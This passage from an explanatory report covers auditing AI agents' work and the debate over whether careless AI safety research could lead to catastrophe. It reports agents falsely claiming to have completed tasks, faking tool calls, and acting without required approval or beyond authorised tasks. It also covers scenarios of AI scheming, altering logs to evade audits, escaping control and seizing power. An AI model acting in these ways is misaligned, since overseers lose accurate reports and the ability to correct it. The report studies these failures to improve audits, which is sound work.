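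| Replication by a separate team | Whether the conclusion survives different code and choices | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Inspection of the final state | Whether files, bookings or payments are as they should be | Anything the inspector did not specify |

Planting faults is the most direct way to estimate *q*. If a company plants 50 faulty items in an audit and the auditors catch 40, *q* is about 0.8. If the same auditors find 12 real faults in 400 items, the true rate is probably nearer 3.75% than 3%. In Song's experiment, the mixed pair of AI reviewers found 57% of the planted errors. At that rate, a company would need to check 262 items, instead of 149, to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of items.

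A rerun can confirm a misleading result. Suppose again that the power company's agent trained a forecasting method 20 times and reported the best run, with an error of 4.3%. A rerun with the same random settings would give 4.3% again, even though the average error with new settings would be about 5.0%. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, also warns that code may run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. ReAgent, an auditing system from *Beyond the Text* (2026), therefore compares a paper's code with its claims as well as running the code.

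Replication by a separate team can catch bad choices that a rerun would repeat, but it costs the most. When the teams disagree, either could be wrong, and if both use the same AI model, both may repeat its mistakes. AI agents can't easily replace the second team yet. *AI for Auto-Research* cites PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark on which agents fell far short of people at reproducing published research.

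### Inspecting what the agent left behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with an example in which a traveller asks an agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches such failures. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the same fictional records. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change the records only through the tools provided. At the end, a program compares the records with the required result. The agent can reach that result in any way, but an extra or missing change fails the run. A judge model answers a narrow yes-or-no question for each of a few requirements that no record captures, such as warning the customer that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

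*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Each model attempted each workflow 20 times.

In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, twelve of the models failed 79,853 of 121,680 runs. A reviewer who relied on three signs instead of checking the records would have passed 67% of those failures: the agent's last message signalled completion, it had used at least one tool that changes records, and its last tool result contained no explicit error. In 43% of the failures, the agent had made a change nobody asked for, and in 25% it had left out a required one.

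Some of the agents behind the 67% may have misunderstood the request, and a run can fail over something as minor as a missing tag, so the figure is not a rate of false reports. The tasks were also synthetic, and some of the models were weak.

The repeated runs show that one success is weak evidence that an agent can do a task reliably. GPT-5.4 passed 65% of its runs but passed only 25% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 passed a similar share of its runs, 66.5%, but passed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Even 20 passes in a row are not conclusive, since an agent that fails a task 14% of the time will still pass 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

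### Tracing a number to its source

A number in an agent's paper can appear in the agent's files and still belong to the wrong experiment. The automatic checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues published in October 2026 tries to trace each number to its source. It finds every matching value in the result files and scores each match by how many words its label shares with the text around the number in the paper. It then does the same for up to ten decoys, which are copies of the number with slightly different final digits. It certifies the number only if its score is high enough and higher than every decoy's.

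For example, the checker certified one paper's "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits because the agent's files had a matching value labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It did not certify another paper's result of 0.1000 because the best match was a configuration setting.

Annotators judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) came from the right source. When the team gave it altered values that were certain to be wrong, it certified 1.3% of them. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the results. Claude Opus 5.5, reviewing the same numbers, accepted far more of the traceable ones than the checker did, but also almost three times as many of the untraceable ones.

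| | Accepted by the checker | Accepted by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable numbers (158) | 78 | About 150 |
| Numbers without the right source (53) | 7 | 19 |

A number can still be correct if the checker does not certify it. Annotators traced 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers to the right source. The checker often missed these 80 because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match, or because another entry in the files had a similar label. A company that rejected every uncertified number would lose 80 good ones to stop 46 bad ones, so it should have a person check them instead. Certified numbers can also be misleading, because the checker does not test whether the experiment was sound.

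The checker's results also point to a possible weakness in the AI judge used for *Into the Unknown*. The judge rated the papers by Opus 5.5 almost as highly for integrity as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in the Opus 5.5 papers, compared with 63% for Sol. The judge had only about two or three criteria per paper on tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly while its other numbers are harder to trace. That possibility is a good reason to check numbers chosen at random instead of only the prominent ones.

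### Following other claims back to the evidence

Many claims contain no number to match. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that helps a person trace such claims. The tool records an agent's session from outside, so it doesn't rely on the agent's description of its own work. A model then groups the records into steps and links them. The links show, for example, that a command used a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can work back from the final claim to the original records.

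In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The final report mentioned one passing test run, but LEDGER showed that an earlier run had tested the main behaviour, and that the agent had later noticed a problem with missing nodes, fixed it and added a separate test. This let the reviewer see which test covered which part of the code.

This should make each check faster and may also raise *q*, but the only evidence is two demonstrations, neither of which measured how many errors reviewers caught. The model that builds the links can also get them wrong, so the tool keeps the original records visible, and its developers call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth.

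### Audits in other fields

Manufacturers often decide whether to accept a batch by testing a sample, a practice called acceptance sampling. For example, a buyer might test 125 parts and accept the batch if no more than three are defective. By the binomial formula, this rule accepts 96% of batches in which 1% of parts are defective, but only 12% of those in which 5% are. Acceptance sampling works well for parts that a gauge can measure, because testing then catches nearly every defect in the sample (*q* is close to 1). No such gauge exists for an AI-written analysis, and the fault rate can change whenever the developer updates the model or the user sets a harder task.

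Financial auditors also use samples, but they generally focus more on large amounts, which helps them catch rare, expensive errors. They may ask a bank to confirm a client's balance rather than rely on the client's books, much as ThinkingBox checks the booking instead of the agent's message.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 psychology study that used statcheck, a program that automatically recalculates p-values from a paper's other reported statistics. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. The study covered roughly 250,000 results, far more than a team of auditors could have checked by hand, but statcheck would not have flagged numbers from the wrong experiment if they were consistent with each other.

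### Who pays for the checking?

Automatic tests are cheap to run once someone has written them. By Microsoft's figures, all 10,140 ThinkingBox runs with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $1,900 in model usage. That figure excludes the simulated customers, the judge, the computing infrastructure, and the work of designing 507 tasks and specifying the correct result for each.

Human audits take much more time. If each check takes an hour and has an 80% chance of catching the fault in an affected item (*q* = 0.8), auditors need 186 hours to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of items. For a fault that affects one item in a thousand, they need 3,744 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

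The organisation that pays for an audit may not be the one that benefits. A consultancy pays to check its report, while its client bears much of the loss from an error that nobody finds. An AI developer could audit its model once for thousands of customers, which would be more efficient than each customer doing so, but it has a commercial interest in a good result. Hiring an outside auditor doesn't remove this conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a problem that also exists in financial auditing. Customers or a regulator could pay instead, though each customer would have a reason to let the others pay.

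### When audits become training data

Microsoft also used ThinkingBox's final-state check as a training reward. In one benchmark task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunding money and telling the traveller it was done. After training on 187 other tasks, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. Across the benchmark, the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107.

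The training tasks used different business areas and policies from the benchmark, so the model did not simply memorise the answers. But they shared the benchmark's simulator and style of grading, and Microsoft has not tested whether the improvement carries over to unrelated settings. Microsoft also warns that such a reward covers only what the checks specify.

Training on an audit's results can improve the work but make the audit less informative. Suppose 10% of a company's AI work is faulty and its audit can recognise 80% of the faults. If training removes every fault the audit can recognise, only 2% of the work is still faulty, but *q*, the share of faults the audit can recognise, has fallen from 0.8 to zero. The audit will then find no faults however large the sample is, and the company may conclude that none remain. To avoid this, the company could keep some tests out of training and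 regularly plant new kinds of fault to remeasure *q*.

### What an outside audit of an AI developer would need

An outside auditor with only a released model and its test scores could not detect most careless work. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing what a system did from trustworthy evidence, and argues that no agent system can be accountable without it. At an AI developer, that evidence would include transcripts and tool logs. Agents should not be able to alter these records, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their tool calls during the Hugging Face break-in.

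The auditor would also need to choose the sample from a full list of assigned tasks, including abandoned runs. Otherwise the developer could supply only its best work, and the auditor would not see how many attempts an agent had made before reporting a good result. For safety research, the auditor could rerun some experiments with new random settings and have a separate team try to replicate the most important findings. For the written assessment, *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes the useful standard that every claim should trace back through recorded evidence to its original source. This would expose missing experiments and misattributed numbers, but it would not settle whether the experiments covered the situations that matter, and even an expert auditor's *q* may be low on that question.

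Finally, the auditor would have to examine the developer's own checks. They could plant faults to measure how much the developer's graders and AI reviewers miss, and could check training records for tests the models had already learned to pass. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) examined the disclosures for 24 AI research systems and found that only 38% described how the results had been verified as new. It recommends that the system or model that produces a claim should not be the only one to accept it. A developer that let one copy of a model write a safety assessment and another copy approve it would not meet that standard.

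## Could careless work alone lead to catastrophe?

Several AI safety researchers think it could. John Wentworth, one of them, argues that plausible but wrong safety research is a likelier path to human extinction than scheming by the first very capable AI systems. The early steps of such arguments have some evidence behind them, because agents do overstate their work and reviewers do miss faults. The later steps, in which a new model turns out to be dangerous and people can't undo the mistake, are extrapolation. (Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.)

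### A dangerous model that looks safe

The most direct route runs through the research that a company uses to decide whether its next model is safe:

1. The company relies on AI agents for most of this research.
2. Some of the research is wrong in ways that reviewers miss.
3. The errors make the next model look safer than it is.
4. That model is in fact dangerous, because it has goals its developers did not intend and the ability to act on them.
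5. The company deploys it, and would not have done so with an accurate assessment.
6. Nobody corrects the mistake in time.

The agents that do the research can contribute to a catastrophe without having any aim beyond finishing the task. But their carelessness only removes a safeguard, and the danger has to come from the next model, which may well be scheming.

Companies already use agents for much of this work. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude was writing almost all research code, running automated audits for misalignment and reading most of the transcripts. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect hidden errors in such research, but nobody has measured how many there are.

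### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth (2025) makes a version of this argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which criticises AI control, a field that tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are scheming. His simplified model has an early AI of roughly human ability that can speed up research, and a later superintelligence. He thinks the early AI probably won't kill everyone itself. Its most important job is to work out how to align the superintelligence, and it can fail at that without any bad intent.

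In Wentworth's account, a company's alignment team asks an early AI to solve alignment and gets "slop", which looks fine at first glance. The team wrongly concludes that the problem is solved, because it has only worked on weaker systems and can't test the solution on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company then has the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or never. Wentworth compares this to an image search for baby peacocks that returned AI-made pictures of chicks with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one has no easy way to tell.

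He adds several variants. The AI might flatter the team with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If a researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal, it might produce a plausible defence with a fatal loophole, because that is easier than solving the problem. Somebody might correctly establish that the AI isn't scheming, but that wouldn't show that its solution works. In other variants, people are mostly at fault. For example, the company might implement a simplified version of the team's solution that doesn't work.

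A commenter under Wentworth's essay tried the model with invented numbers: a 10% chance that the early AI causes a catastrophe and a 99% chance that superintelligence does so later. The chance of survival is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Removing the early risk completely would raise it to only 1%, while cutting the later risk from 99% to 98% would double it to 1.8%. (The commenter nevertheless concluded that both problems deserve billions of dollars.)

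The comparison changes if superintelligence is less dangerous. If the later risk is 20%, the chance of survival is 72%. Removing the early risk would add 8 percentage points, while cutting the later risk by one point would add only 0.9. Wentworth's ranking therefore depends on his belief that superintelligence will very probably be fatal unless somebody solves alignment first.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, accepted much of the criticism but still thought that control deserved perhaps 20% of safety research effort. Preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed clearly useful to him. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement but had not argued it out. By his account, he expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

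### Institutions that steer by the wrong measures

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a slower route, with no single fatal decision. In outline:

1. Institutions hand more of their decisions to AI systems and give them targets that are easy to measure.
2. The systems get very good at meeting the targets, which drift away from what people wanted.
3. People rely on AI-written reports to spot the problem, and those reports also make things look good.
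4. People repair the worst gaps, but the repairs get harder as the systems become more complex.
5. Eventually people can't understand or redirect the institutions that govern their lives.

One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce the number of crime reports. A longer reporting form would do that, and a survey of only the people who completed it would show high satisfaction. The city could easily fix this. Christiano worries about a world with so many such systems, each adjusting to the last fix, that people can't keep up.

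Targets distorted institutions long before AI, but there is much less evidence that institutions will fall permanently behind on repairs. Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations, OpenAI withdrew its support for two flawed coding tests, and the software company that doubled its output did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. These cases are small and recent, but so far they look more like ordinary institutional mistakes than a loss of control.

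The problem grows beyond careless work in a later Christiano story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay describes. In it, the systems that monitor an automated economy become corrupted too, and AI systems eventually take over.

### When looking successful becomes a goal

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) starts from the same training incentives but ends in a deliberate seizure of power:

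1. Training rewards work that looks successful, so an AI learns to seek apparent success or the reward itself.
2. Developers train it on longer tasks with real-world results, and it comes to care about its apparent success over longer periods.
3. It hides failures and interferes with whatever measures them, so that nobody finds out later.
4. It becomes capable enough to overpower the people who could correct it.
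5. It takes control because that is the most reliable way to secure what it wants.

An AI is no longer merely careless when it starts protecting a goal that outlasts the task. An agent that leaves nine files unread and claims to have read them may have no goal beyond that task. If it also alters the company's logs so that next month's audit will find nothing, it is deceiving its overseers for a longer-term purpose, which is called scheming.

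Alex Mallen examines this transition in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). A fitness-seeking AI wants to do well in training and evaluation, for example by getting a high reward. Mallen describes four ways this could end in disaster:

- **Potemkin work.** The AI does good work only where somebody might check, so its safety research is an impressive façade.
- **Instability.** One copy of the AI adopts an ambitious long-term goal and passes it to others through shared memory or messages. This could start by chance and might need to happen only once.
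- **Manipulation.** A person or another AI offers the system rewards in return for help against its developers.
- **Outcome enforcement.** The AI seizes control so that nobody can take its reward away.

Of the risks Mallen attributes to fitness-seeking, only Potemkin work is careless work, and it could again cause harm through a wrong safety assessment. He considers it the main near-term risk. He thinks instability is currently the most plausible way for an AI inside a company to cause a catastrophe directly, but only "among implausible options".

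Mallen also explains why these systems should be safer than schemers. Developers could often give them what they seek without giving up much, separate copies have little reason to cooperate, and their misbehaviour tends to become visible early. But developers who train away the misbehaviour they can see may end up with an AI that hides it better. He calls the analysis speculative.

The experiment on o3 supports the first part of the argument, because training made the model much more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. The agents that faked tool calls during the Hugging Face break-in show that AI agents can also interfere with records. Neither finding shows that a wish to look successful develops into a lasting goal that an AI would seize power to achieve.

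### Greenblatt's five scenarios

Greenblatt sorts possible futures into five regimes, which he calls caricatures and expects to blend in practice.

| Scenario | What the AI systems do |
|---|---|
| Slopolis | Produce poor work that looks good wherever checking is hard, perhaps without knowing that it is poor |
| Hackistan | Cheat blatantly and in increasingly sophisticated ways, which people can often detect afterwards but struggle to stop |
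| Schemeria | Pursue their own long-term goals, and people know it, perhaps after catching them repeatedly |
| Lurkville | Scheme, but wait and avoid getting caught |
| Easyland | Carry good behaviour over to new tasks, without scheming |

Lurkville would look like Easyland from the outside. People could tell them apart only if they knew that their AI systems could not yet scheme without getting caught.

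At the start of 2025, Greenblatt expected something like Hackistan. By April 2026 he thought Slopolis was more likely around the time that AI fully automates AI research, partly extrapolating from the behaviour he saw in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. More capable models might still behave this way if some work remains hard to check. He also thought scheming was less likely while models had neither reasoning that people can't read nor a large shared memory that people can't inspect.

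This forecast may not hold, because Greenblatt thinks developers will probably add at least one of those features before full automation. If they do, he would worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville. He also worries about them at much higher levels of capability, regardless of the design.

He thinks Slopolis is dangerous because companies will have to hand over safety research quickly. Even getting the chance of a takeover by vastly superhuman AI below 30% would, he thinks, require a lot of new research that people could not judge well. His concern is close to Wentworth's, but he is more hopeful about remedies and about some employees of AI companies noticing the problem.

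### Wouldn't careless AI also be bad at building better AI?

A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025), a proposal for work on making AI less sloppy, objected that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. The commenter argued that such an AI's ideas for improving itself should fail as often as its ideas for safety, and that work good enough to end humanity could hardly be slop.

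Demski replied that the careless AI and the one that causes the catastrophe are different systems. The careless one persuades people to adopt weak safety measures. They keep building more powerful models, and a later model schemes. Developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement helps now and discard it if it doesn't, but its long-term effects are harder to check, so the improvements that cause trouble later are ones that appeared to work.

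He pictures an AI's abilities as a plateau that ends in a cliff. The AI does very well on everything people can easily test, so they assume it will also do well on tasks slightly beyond those, where it fails badly. He had watched a developer call a new coding tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose enthusiasm over several hours. He thinks that with better tools, the disappointment could take months or years to set in.

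Mallen agrees that capabilities research tolerates sloppiness better than safety research does, because experiments soon show whether scores have improved. This fits Anthropic's trials, where agents did well when a number measured success. Nobody has measured how much carelessness slows either kind of research, but as Carlsmith argues, bad evaluation should slow capabilities work to some extent. Mallen adds that a general slowdown could even help if people used the time to do the safety work themselves.

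The same commenter's second objection is harder to answer. The early AI might honestly say "I don't know" how to align a superintelligence, and the company might build one anyway. In that case, a careless answer would have made no difference. Demski acknowledged that his argument depends partly on companies taking their own AI's doubts seriously.

### Wouldn't a capable AI know that its work was poor?

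Another commenter argued in response to Wentworth that an AI as capable as a good alignment researcher should recognise its own slop. The reply was that a language model able to imitate a good researcher can also imitate a mediocre one, and while imitating the mediocre one it has no particular reason to think about what the better one would write. Even an AI that recognised the risk might not act on it, because training does not reward the extra effort.

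Greenblatt's experience suggests that both sides are partly right, since his models often recognised a flaw when asked but had not mentioned it unprompted. Asking may not work on research questions that experts disagree about, because the AI may have no better answer to give.

A related suggestion was to test the AI on problems with checkable answers. Solving old puzzles in physics, for example, would show that it can produce more than slop. Wentworth's side replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in physics and still produce slop in alignment, where training favours whatever appeals to the evaluators. The contrast between machine-checked proofs and unreliable research papers in 2026 gives this reply some support.

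### Would developers notice?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when this was unsafe.

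Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the difficulty of building an agent that persists through obstacles but stays within its limits. So a developer can reduce one kind of careless work and still end up with a model that reports its work less accurately.

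This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost because of a model's false reporting. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But OpenAI could compare what the model said with what it did, whereas a wrong judgement in a safety assessment leaves no such discrepancy in the transcript. The public reports also don't establish why the model gave false accounts, so the case could involve apparent-success-seeking, something closer to scheming, or both.

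Greenblatt expects people to be able to notice Slopolis, but thinks companies are biased against noticing it and may struggle to fix it. Mallen similarly doubts that any single incident will be alarming enough to make developers stop.

### Could people recover from the mistake?

People have recovered from nearly every documented failure so far. A Replit user restored his database, and Deloitte corrected its report. Leike expects the move to automated alignment research to be a series of small improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards as the models change. He also expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, and to use what they learn to correct errors that the models share.

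The counterargument is that a single failed safety assessment may be irreversible, because a sufficiently capable model could prevent people from correcting it. A model that waits for a good opportunity would give no warning. Leike also acknowledges that automated research may get stuck on "fuzzy tasks", such as choosing good research directions, and says there has been little progress in improving models at them.

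AI systems more capable than today's, but still under control, might also produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous, a possibility that one otherwise admiring reader of Wentworth's essay thought it gave too little weight. People might then slow down before making the irreversible mistake, unless each company decided it could proceed more safely than its rivals.

### Which premises are in dispute?

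| Premise | Main reason for doubt | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers will miss serious errors in AI-written safety research | People may keep checking the important results | They miss errors in other AI work; nobody has measured this for safety research |
| Carelessness harms safety research more than capabilities research | Bad work should fail in both | Agents do better where a score measures success; no direct comparison of the two |
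| An accurate assessment would have stopped the company | Companies may go ahead anyway | OpenAI shelved one model over faults it could measure |
| Repairs to institutions will fall behind | Institutions correct many errors | Many small failures, but no lasting loss of control |
| Seeking apparent success will grow into a long-term goal | It may remain a set of narrow habits | Training can make models attend more to graders; the lasting goal is extrapolation |
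| A later model will be dangerous and people won't be able to stop it | Gradual progress may give them time to solve alignment | Extrapolation, since nobody has built a superintelligence |

### What odds do they give?

Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully. He thinks most of the danger comes from other sources and that slop is the typical path to disaster, but he doesn't estimate its probability. Mallen thinks his four mechanisms account for most of the risk from misalignment other than scheming, but he gives no figure either.

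Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. His estimate covers scheming as well as careless work, and depends on much more effort than companies and governments may make. Transformer also quotes Leike's warning that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," though he is more optimistic than Greenblatt about solving it and gives no percentage.

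None of these is an estimate for careless work alone, and any such estimate would depend heavily on its assumptions. The route to catastrophe through a wrong safety assessment has six steps. If each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the probability of all six is about 26%. At 50% per step, it is less than 2%.
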